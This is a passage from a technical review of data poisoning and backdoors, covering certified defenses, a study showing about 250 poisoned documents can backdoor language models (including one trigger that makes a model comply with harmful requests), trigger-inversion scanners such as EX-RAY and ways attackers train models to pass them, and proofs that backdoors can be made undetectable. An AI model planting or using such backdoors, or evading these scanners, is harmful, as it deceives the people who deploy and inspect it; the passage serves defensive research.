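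Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this can hurt the learning of rare features. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. In a long-tailed mixture, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain many examples that are the only ones of their kind. Some come from subpopulations that will turn up again, and others are oddities that probably won't. A learner can't tell which is which from a single example, so it has to learn the labels of both to benefit from the useful ones.

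Feldman's main result puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-of-a-kind training examples that the model gets wrong).

If α is the frequency of a subpopulation and n the number of training examples, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman calculates the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. It is about 0.47/n for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy. The lowest possible error in this setting is about 15% with ten classes.

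The argument extends to wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. Feldman makes an exception for a mislabelled example that resembles many correctly labelled ones, because the learner can infer the right label from them. This exception applies to a horse with a red square if the network groups it with other horses. If the network groups it with other pictures containing red squares, learning its label is the same strategy that works for okapis. Feldman notes that subpopulations come from the learner's representation and need not match human categories.

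Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real image collections. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and compared models that had seen a given image with models that had not. They measured memorisation as

Pr[correct label on the image | trained with it] − Pr[correct label on the image | trained without it].

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found that for 1,298 of the 50,000 test images, exactly one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points.

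These measurements support the theory, but the effect is modest. The memorised images contributed only 0.8 points more than random ones, and the 1,298 test images are 2.6% of the total. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features, which would make losing them more harmful.

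Rare examples therefore can't explain most of the accuracy that Levine and Feizi's method loses on CIFAR-10. A model trained on 200 photographs also fails to learn common features. Handwritten digits vary much less, and Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation matters little for them. On digits, the vote stayed above 93% accurate even when the training set was split into 3,000 parts of about 20 images each. But average accuracy can hide larger losses for some groups. Feldman uses his theory to explain earlier findings that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most for the less common groups in a dataset.

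### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison even a better defense could tolerate. The conjecture is that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defense using N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With more poison than that, n examples drawn from the training set would probably include a poisoned one. If a task needs 500 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100.

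Partition voting comes close to this limit. A defender can divide the data into N/n parts of n examples each, where n is just enough to train a model that is right more often than not. The certificate is then a fixed fraction of N/n. If the conjecture is true, getting substantially larger certificates requires learners that need less data.

The conjecture deals with one input at a time, so it also applies to the okapis. A learner must draw about 2,500 of the 50,000 images to expect one okapi, so N/n is about 20. Twenty changes are enough for an attack, because the attacker can replace all 20 okapi pictures. The tolerance is low because okapis are rare, and a better defense could not raise it much.

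Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for three simplified tasks. In the first, the inputs already form k perfect clusters, and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker who changes about 1/k of the training set can defeat any defense. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each one. In the third, each class follows a bell-shaped distribution.

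Their experiments also fit the conjecture. They trained the voting models on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard way to get more out of limited data. On CIFAR-10, the models reached similar accuracy with half as many images, and the certificates roughly doubled. On road signs, the models needed a quarter to a third as many images, and the certificates more than tripled.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate an attacker who wants errors on many inputs at once, because each input may require different poison. This objection is weaker for backdoors, since the same poisoned examples work for every input that carries the trigger.

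### Natural triggers fall outside the guarantee

Let g(D, x) be the answer of the vote on input x after training on D. If D is the poisoned training set, D₀ the clean one and τ(x) the input with the trigger added, the certificate guarantees that

g(D, τ(x)) = g(D₀, τ(x)).

A certified defense guarantees that the model gives the same answer on a triggered input as it would have given after clean training. But a user wants the answer that a cleanly trained model would give on the input without the trigger. These two answers agree only if the trigger has no effect on a clean model. Wang and Feizi state this condition when they write that the guarantee covers backdoor attacks provided the attacker can't succeed by adding the trigger to test inputs without poisoning any training data.

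The red square meets this condition because a clean model barely responds to it. The yellow circle that makes ImageNet models answer "tennis ball" does not meet it. Models trained on clean data might vote "tennis ball" by a wide margin, and the certificate would then correctly prove that no small poisoning attack was responsible for the wrong answer. Reese and colleagues warn that natural triggers make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a maliciously attacked one, and a poisoning certificate helps only against the attack.

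Voting may not weaken natural triggers much either. It suppresses patterns that appear in few training examples, but small yellow balls appear in most of the tennis ball pictures, so most of the models will learn them. Tao and colleagues found that natural triggers carry over between models trained on the same dataset, but each of those models was trained on all of it, so the result doesn't show how many of 250 models trained on separate parts would share a trigger.

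Levine and Feizi's certificates are also for ordinary test images. Even a pattern that doesn't change the result of the vote may change some models' votes and narrow the gap, so the certificate could be smaller for an image carrying that pattern than for the same image without it.

### Certificates that cover changes to the input

Randomized smoothing can protect against changes to both the training data and the test input. The defender trains many models on randomly altered versions of the training data, runs each model on a randomly altered version of the input, and takes a vote. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, the attacker's changes can shift the vote only slightly.

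*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. RAB adds random noise to every training image and trains each model on the full noisy set. BagFlip trains each model on a small random sample of the training set, with some pixel values and labels randomly changed. RAB's guarantee holds only if the total size of the attacker's changes stays below a limit, while BagFlip's depends on how many values the attacker changes.

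Rose and Oprea's own method combines random bags with several kinds of noise. Its guarantee has four limits: the number of poisoned training examples, the change to each image, the change to each label and the change to the test input. For every training set S′ and input x′ within those limits of the originals S and x,

g(S, x) = g(S′, x′).

The guarantee still holds when an attacker changes only the input and leaves the training set alone. It therefore covers natural triggers as well as planted ones, as long as they change the input by no more than the limit.

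Rose and Oprea tested this on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by at most 1 in L2 norm, and could not change labels. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the method gave a correct and certified answer for more than 45% of test images, while RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

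The bags account for the difference. The training set has 13,007 images, so 2% is about 260. RAB has to mask all 260 changes together, which can add up to √260, or about 16, in L2 norm. If each bag held 100 images, it would contain about two poisoned ones, with a combined change of about 1.4. Masking that takes much less noise, so the models can still classify the digits.

A certified accuracy of 45% is low for a task with two possible answers. A program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answer. The method improves greatly on RAB, but this result doesn't show that it is ready for use. When the attacker could change labels but not the test image, the method certified some answers with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned.

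The limits on size also exclude most of the triggers that attackers use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of 1, so the guarantee for digits barely covers Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5, and a solid 3 × 3 square can change an image by about 5.2, about ten times that limit.

Raising the limit would create another problem, because a model whose answer no patch of a certain size can change will also ignore patches that should change it, such as the diagonal bar that marks the end of a speed limit. Input certificates thus make a model insensitive to small patterns, just as poisoning certificates make it insensitive to rare examples.

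*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies a model's training process directly, an approach it describes as complementary to voting. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts partition voting to graphs, where examples are linked and may depend on one another.

### 250 poisoned documents

Certificates for images cover at most a few percent of the training set, but a percentage is the wrong measure for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant, even when the training set contains hundreds of billions of words. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words)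 per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tested this with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Attacking the largest models took no more poisoned documents, even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Clean text doesn't dilute the attack because it doesn't contain the trigger.

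Smaller experiments gave similar results for a trigger that switches a model from English to German and for one that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The main result is about gibberish, which is easy to measure but less useful to an attacker than many other outputs. The largest model was also small by current standards.

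Partition voting could in principle certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, but it would need at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens used for the largest models among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model, 500 times smaller than the original. The theorem also assumes a vote among a fixed set of answers, so the models might have to vote on each word of a reply.

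The Lethal Dose Conjecture helps explain the difficulty. If a task needs a fixed amount of text n, then N/n grows with the training set size N, and a defense should be able to tolerate more poison. Souly and colleagues' results show that ordinary training doesn't benefit in this way, but partition voting could. However, developers train large models on so much text because they want abilities that smaller amounts don't produce. For those abilities n is close to N, so under the conjecture a defense can tolerate almost no poison.

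An ensemble of 500 language models would also lose rare knowledge. If only 100 documents mention a fact, at most 100 of the models can learn it, and the other 400 can outvote them. An answer certified against 250 insertions or deletions could not depend on those 100 documents, whether they came from an attacker or from the only people who knew the fact.

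## Telling planted from natural triggers by inspecting the trained model

If two training sets match file for file, the models trained on them match too, so inspecting a model can't reveal anything about the data's history that isn't already in the files. But training can make a difference in the data easier to see, as it did with Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures. Many defenders also have to inspect the model because they receive only that and perhaps a few clean images. TrojAI, the American intelligence programme on backdoor detection, focused on these defenders.

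### Searching for the smallest trigger

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions. The scanner takes one class, such as "airplane", and searches for the smallest patch that, when added to a few clean images of other things, makes the model label nearly all of them "airplane". It adjusts the patch's shape and colours step by step, as Tao and colleagues did when searching for natural triggers, then repeats the search for every other class. If a model has ten classes, and nine of the patches cover about 80 pixels each while the tenth covers only 9, the scanner reports a planted trigger for the tenth class.

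This test relies on two assumptions. The first is that attackers choose small triggers, which are harder to notice. The second is that, without a planted trigger, getting the model to classify an image of a horse as a truck takes a patch large enough to show much of a truck.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, show how both assumptions fail. They found a 25 × 25 pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. Two similar classes may differ only in a small detail, and a patch showing that detail can be as small as a planted trigger. The triggers they recovered averaged 25.8 in size for five clean CIFAR-10 models and 19 for five poisoned ones.

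The problem was worse in TrojAI's second round, in which models had to recognise artificial traffic signs. One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), reported this model as poisoned. ABS had found a patch that resembled the target class's symbol.

Some TrojAI triggers affect only a single victim class, so a scanner may have to search for a trigger between each pair of classes. A model with 25 classes has 600 pairs, counting both directions, and any of them might have a small natural trigger. ABS shortens the search by picking likely target classes from the behaviour of internal neurons.

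A stricter limit on size doesn't solve the problem, because planted triggers can be large. The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it misclassified more than 400 of the 552 clean models as poisoned.

### Comparing the trigger with a natural difference

EX-RAY takes a trigger found by another scanner and compares it with the natural difference between the original class and the target class. For a trigger that makes the model classify hummingbirds as juncos, EX-RAY labels it natural if it uses the features that normally distinguish the two birds, and planted if it uses other features.

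To find the features, Liu and colleagues split the network in two. The first part, g, turns an image into a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image certain patterns appear. The second part, h, turns the feature maps into an answer. Let x_v be an image of the victim class V and x_t an image of the target class T. A mask M gives each feature map a value from 0 (keep it) to 1 (replace it with the other image's map). The method looks for the smallest mask that makes both of these true:

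- h((1 − M) · g(x_v) + M · g(x_t)) = T
- h(M · g(x_v) + (1 − M) · g(x_t)) = V

Swapping the selected feature maps must therefore turn the hummingbird into a junco and the junco into a hummingbird. The second condition matters because a trigger can hide hummingbird features as well as add junco features. In one clean model, the trigger looked like the target class's symbol, but masks that met only the first condition had just one feature map in common, while masks that met both had many.

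The method calculates one mask, M₁, from clean images of the two classes, and another, M₂, from victim images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose M₁ selects ten feature maps, M₂ selects eight, and six are in both. The overlap is six out of eight, so the trigger counts as natural if β is 0.5. If the masks shared only one feature map, it would count as planted. Because the search can settle on different masks that do the same job, the method also calls a trigger natural if each mask can take the other's place for more than 80% of the images.

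A simpler comparison, measuring how close triggered images come to clean target images inside the network, doesn't tell planted triggers from natural ones. Liu and colleagues found a distance of 0.59 for a planted purple polygon and 0.74 for the natural trigger between the blue octagons, so the planted trigger came closer to its target class. EX-RAY works better because it considers only the features that separate the two classes.

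The table shows Liu and colleagues' results from using EX-RAY to check the triggers that ABS found. The planted triggers were polygons, photo filters or, in the ImageNet models, patches.

| Models | Poisoned models caught by ABS | Still caught with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | Still flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
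| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

For polygon triggers in round 2, EX-RAY removed 91% of the false alarms but also 22% of the correct detections. Adding it to ABS raised overall accuracy from 71.0% to 88.3%. Calling every model clean would have scored 66.7%, only slightly less than ABS alone.

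Liu and colleagues also entered the combined method in the competition. They could adjust their settings on the training models but did not know which test models contained a planted trigger. Adding EX-RAY raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55, barely above guessing, to 0.90 in round 4.

These results are good evidence that most of the planted triggers in TrojAI used different features from those that naturally separate the classes. Unlike most studies of triggers, this one used clean models and natural features for comparison. However, the programme did not try to make its polygons resemble the target class, and an attacker might try to do so with their triggers.

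### Triggers that EX-RAY misjudges

One of EX-RAY's mistakes shows how an attacker could benefit from such a choice. In a poisoned traffic-sign model, signs in the victim and target classes had different border colours, one red and one white, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. Because red already helped separate the two classes, EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. An attacker could arrange this deliberately, for instance by planting antlers as a trigger for "deer". One of the natural triggers that Liu and colleagues recovered from a clean CIFAR-10 model resembled antlers. Poisoning would only strengthen a response the model already had, so EX-RAY would have no foreign feature to detect.

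EX-RAY made the opposite mistake on a clean model with two classes whose symbols were so similar that a small, arbitrary change could turn one into the other. The patch that ABS found didn't resemble the difference between the symbols, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. It might make the same error on natural triggers that no person would connect with their target class, such as the patch Tao and colleagues found in VGG16. EX-RAY measures whether a trigger uses the natural differences between two classes, which is often a good clue to the trigger's origin but doesn't establish it.

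Attackers can also train a model to pass the test. Liu and colleagues penalised differences between the network's response to triggered images and its response to clean images of the target class. With a moderate penalty, the trigger still worked 99% of the time, and EX-RAY caught the poisoned model but also flagged 20% of clean ones. With a penalty ten times larger, EX-RAY flagged 65% of clean models, which makes it useless. However, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean images fell to 82%, compared with 89% under the weakest penalty, which made that attack easier to notice. Cryptography can set firmer limits on what an inspector can find.

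A repair experiment gives some further evidence of a difference. Liu and colleagues took the five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models and retrained each to give correct answers despite the triggers they had recovered. When they then searched for new triggers, the average size had risen from 19 to 97 in the poisoned models but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0). This is what one would expect if a model can do without a planted trigger but needs the features that a natural trigger uses. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, though, and a planted trigger made from useful features might be just as hard to remove.

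### Two counts of misleading clean models

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. This agrees with the 218 clean models, or 39.5%, that ABS wrongly flagged when it searched for patches of up to 900 pixels. The figure depends on the patch size limit, since ABS flagged more than 70% when the limit was 3,200 pixels.

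For each round, Reese and colleagues took every team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had classified as poisoned. They treated these models as candidates for natural vulnerabilities. These candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the 12 rounds, but only 2 of 72 in round 2.

The two figures for round 2 are compatible. The 40% comes from a single scanner, before EX-RAY or any other check removed false alarms, and with a size limit high enough to catch most of the planted triggers. The 2 of 72 comes from each team's best detector on a different set of models. Those detectors did not all use trigger inversion, and some could recognise a natural trigger and ignore it.

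Counting only the models that misled at least half of the teams also leaves out many individual errors. Suppose five teams each wrongly flag 20% of clean models, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only about 6% of the clean models, or about four out of 72, would mislead three or more teams. Liu and colleagues report that most teams in round 2 had many false alarms, which could have been spread over different models.

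Neither figure is a count of natural triggers, unlike Tao and colleagues' total of 315, which came from a direct search. Reese and colleagues didn't check whether the models that misled the teams contained any natural triggers.

They compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random groups of the same size to look for settings the misjudged models had in common. In round 4, the only significant difference was that the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training. The misjudged models in round 5 also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, but they differed in other ways too. For example, half of the 36 were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

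The link with adversarial training is surprising, because Liu and colleagues say the programme introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and they found that ABS raised fewer false alarms in that round than in round 2. Adversarial training might reduce natural triggers in general and still make some clean models look unusual to a detector. The evidence is too weak to tell whether it does, because rounds 2 and 3 differed in more than one way, the link did not appear in every round, and teams correctly judged many of the models with strong adversarial training.

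### Other inputs that activate a backdoor

A scanner wouldn't have to rely on a trigger's size or its resemblance to a class if planted triggers left a distinctive trace in the network. Researchers have found many traces of planted triggers, but to show that a trace is distinctive, they also need to look for it in clean models and in the same model's response to natural features, such as antlers. Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to a sticker, but they didn't compare them with the model's response to an ordinary feature.

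The same gap affects a recent claim about what remains after a defender removes a trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that poisoning creates a region inside the network that many different inputs can reach. They average the network's representation φ over clean images and over the same images with the trigger. The direction from the first average to the second, scaled to a length of 1, is the backdoor direction, d. They then alter each image x, within a limit on the change to each colour value, to maximise

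−L(f(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩.

The first term pushes the model towards the attacker's answer t. The second term, weighted by β, pushes the image's representation along d. Abad and colleagues call the results alternative triggers.

Abad and colleagues tested two published defenses on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of planted trigger. After the defenses, the planted triggers worked on 8% to 21% of images, where chance would give about 10%, but alternative triggers found by search still worked on 63% to 87%. In another experiment, they retrained models to ignore a set of alternative triggers, then searched again. For three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, the new search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

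As a control, Abad and colleagues showed clean models images with the original trigger, and the models gave the attacker's answer about as often as chance. This confirms that poisoning created the response to that trigger. It doesn't show that poisoning created the response to the alternative triggers, because the researchers report no search for alternative triggers in clean models. Ordinary adversarial examples might well produce the attacker's answer too. With changes to each colour value limited to 8/255, an attack that ignored the backdoor direction produced the attacker's answer 98.2% of the time in a CIFAR-10 model whose planted trigger was a white square. Under the same limit, Nakkiran's standard adversarial examples were about as successful against a network without a planted trigger.

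The backdoor direction, d, also doesn't show whether the alternative triggers rely on the backdoor. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all the representations that the final layer assigns to the target class, so if the target is "airplane", the region includes the representations of ordinary airplanes. Moving along d makes the answer "airplane" more likely, but so might moving from the average horse to the average airplane. The researchers could compare these two directions, or search for changes that make the same poisoned model classify horses as trucks. If this search worked as well as the one for "airplane", the success of the alternative triggers would be weak evidence about the backdoor.

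Their alternative triggers also differ from image to image, so they don't meet Tao and colleagues' requirement that one change work on most inputs. The experiments do support warning defenders that a model made to ignore the known trigger may not resist other small changes.

### Traces in three places

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured three traces left by ten backdoor attacks: how much the trigger changes the image, how far poisoned examples are from clean ones in the network's representation, and how much the network's response to the trigger depends on a few influential channels (the parts of the network that produce feature maps). No family of attacks left a small trace on all three measures.

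On CIFAR-10, for example, Narcissus, a clean-label attack, worked 98.9% of the time with 0.3% of the training set poisoned. Its poisoned examples had a separation score of −0.007, on a scale where 0 means two groups overlap and 1 means they are far apart. A standard patch attack with 5% of the training set poisoned scored 0.507. But the Narcissus trigger changed test images more, by 9.98 in L2 norm compared with 2.84 for the patch. A defender who checks only the representation could therefore miss Narcissus even though its trigger might be visible in the images.

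The measurements of the network itself include a clean model for comparison. One estimates how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. The highest value for any channel was 6.09 in the clean CIFAR-10 model. It was higher in 15 of the 19 poisoned models and lower in four, including both models poisoned by Grond, an attack designed to leave little trace in the weights. No threshold would therefore separate the clean model from all the poisoned ones, and with only one clean model, we can't tell how much the value normally varies.

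DFBA, which edits the model's weights directly, was much easier to see. Its trigger changed a channel's activity by 413, compared with at most 14.3 for the attacks that used poisoned data. This suggests that how visible a trigger is depends heavily on how the attacker planted it, and that a model that learned its trigger from examples may look more normal than one that was edited directly.

Tajalli and colleagues also propose a measure that makes more informative use of a clean model. They add a trigger to a set of images and run them through both a poisoned model and a clean one. For each channel, they divide the change in activity the trigger causes in the poisoned model by the change it causes in the clean model, then multiply this ratio by the channel's amplification. Dividing by the clean model's response keeps a trigger from scoring highly just because it changes the image a lot.

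Antlers would probably give a ratio of about 1, because both models have learned to recognise deer. That would show that the response to antlers did not come from poisoning, but not that the network handles antlers and planted triggers differently. A fairer comparison would use two clean models, one trained with pictures of antlers and one without. If the ratio were then as high for antlers as for a planted square, the trace would be a sign that the model had learned a feature, whether or not an attacker planted it.

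### False triggers as a control

In one experiment reported by Reese and colleagues, a control changed the conclusion. They compared a clean question-answering model with a poisoned one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret, and recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages with and without the trigger.

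If the autoencoders had found a feature for the backdoor, adding "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but adding "talkative", a word about as common that wasn't a trigger, produced a similar difference. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a backdoor feature. Without this comparison, they might have mistaken a general difference between the two models for evidence of the backdoor. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it doesn't rule out such a feature.

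Linear probes, a simpler tool, gave a stronger signal in 40 poisoned language models. For each planted trigger, researchers trained probes to recognise when the backdoor was active. A probe takes the average representation of inputs that activate the backdoor, subtracts the average for other inputs, and scores a new input by how far its representation lies along the resulting direction. Across triggers, the best probe had an average AUROC of 0.935, and half scored 0.993 or higher.

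Here too, the researchers used false triggers: in one version of the experiment, some harmless inputs ended with the last word of the real trigger. Probes in that version did no better than guessing before the network had processed the text. Without the false triggers, they scored well even at that stage, probably because they could recognise the trigger's last word. After the first few layers, the probes worked well in both versions, so they were detecting more than a single word.

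The probes worked best when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, with an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. One likely reason is that the probes used the representation of the last word, which the model uses to predict the next one. If the response comes right after the trigger, the representation of the trigger's last word has to contain information about the response.

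A clean model might represent a familiar phrase in the same way. After "once upon a", it has to predict "time", and a probe could probably detect that prediction. Reese and colleagues report no probes on clean models or for ordinary phrases. If a probe for "once upon a" scored as highly as one for a planted trigger, a high score would show that the model had learned a fixed continuation, but not that somebody had planted it.

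## Proofs that a planted backdoor can be undetectable

For certain kinds of model, an attacker who controls the training, and not only the data, can use cryptography to plant a trigger that no improvement to a scanner would reveal. In other cases, a scanner that misses a planted trigger today might find it once improved.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on applications the bank held back for testing. But the company has kept secret information that lets it change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants, and the bank wants to know whether any test could expose the backdoor.

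### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, so an honest training method can produce many different classifiers from the same data. Let h be one of them, with the two possible answers written as +1 and −1. The attacker's method produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no test can reliably tell classifiers like h̃ from classifiers like h. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. Black-box undetectability holds against inspectors who can only send inputs and look at the answers, while white-box undetectability holds even against inspectors who have the complete model, including every weight.

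Undetectability also depends on how much the inspector can compute. Computational undetectability means that no test works in a feasible time, though one may exist that would take far too long to run. Statistical undetectability is stronger, because it means that no test works however long it runs. It requires the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models to be small, since that distance limits the gap between a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

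### What the 2022 proofs cover

The black-box proof works for any training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. These are enough to build digital signatures, which only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input on which the two differ would require forging one. Someone who reads the weights can't find such an input either, but might notice that part of the network checks signatures, so the proof establishes only black-box undetectability.

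The white-box proof covers a much narrower class of models. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden regularity that the key exploits. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and use them as the basis for systems meant to withstand quantum computers. If they are right, no feasible test can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

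This also affects attempts to certify that a finished model is robust. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. An attacker could deliver a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, yet that no feasible test can distinguish from the robust ones. It would therefore pass any efficient inspection that they pass.

### The secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues give four reasons why their backdoors differ from adversarial examples that arise naturally:

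- An attacker can plant a backdoor even if the honest training method would leave no adversarial examples.
- Using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example.
- Proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data does not exclude a backdoor, because the company may have tampered with the random numbers.
- The change to the input is smaller, about d^ε for an input made of d numbers, where ε is small, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. If d is 10,000 and ε is ¼, that is 10 compared with 100.

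The main difference between these backdoors and the natural triggers that researchers have found is the secret key. Anyone can find the natural trigger in VGG16 by searching, but no feasible search of the bank's classifier would reveal the company's key.

Whether an observer can learn to use the backdoor depends on the construction. In the signature-based construction, someone who has seen many altered applications still can't alter a new one to trigger the backdoor, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. In the white-box construction, the attacker adds the same list of numbers to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can find the key by subtracting the original from the altered version. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

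### Backdoored models that are statistically close to honest ones

In the 2022 white-box construction, the honest and backdoored weights do differ, although no feasible test can find the difference. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for some deep networks there is hardly any difference to find. Their proof has three conditions:

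- The first layer multiplies the input by a table A of random, normally distributed numbers. It has m outputs for n inputs, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, g, are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors: a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

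The key is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. The later layers can magnify the difference by at most a factor of b.

Honest models have such lists too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and a good one brings all m outputs close to zero. If a fraction q of the lists does this for each output, about 2ⁿqᵐ should do it for all of them, so good lists exist as long as q is not much below 2^(−n/m). Under standard assumptions about lattices, however, no feasible algorithm can find a list nearly as good as the best ones. The attacker doesn't have to search, because they choose z before generating the random weights.

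This order of events slightly changes which weights are likely to appear. If N(A) is the number of good lists for A, and E[N] its average over honest models, then

probability density of A with a backdoor = honest probability density of A × N(A) / E[N].

If every table had exactly 100 good lists, the honest and backdoored distributions would be identical. The main step in the proof is showing that N(A) varies little compared with its average.

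#### The two bounds

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the advantage of having the key by the backdoor's strength, which is unrelated to the strength of a feature. They take the smallest distance between the outputs for two different inputs that any feasible algorithm can achieve without the key, and divide it by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. If the result is above 1, the key's owner can find two inputs whose outputs are closer together than anyone could feasibly achieve without the key.

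Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the theorem gives these two bounds, where β = b/a measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances:

- total variation distance between honest and backdoored models ≤ √(m/n)
- strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

The more the first layer compresses the input, the harder the backdoor is to detect and the stronger it is. With a million inputs and 10,000 first-layer outputs, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is at least 10²⁵/β. But a common activation function multiplies negative values by 0.01, which can increase β by a factor of 100 at every layer. At that rate, ten layers would reduce the guaranteed strength to about 100,000.

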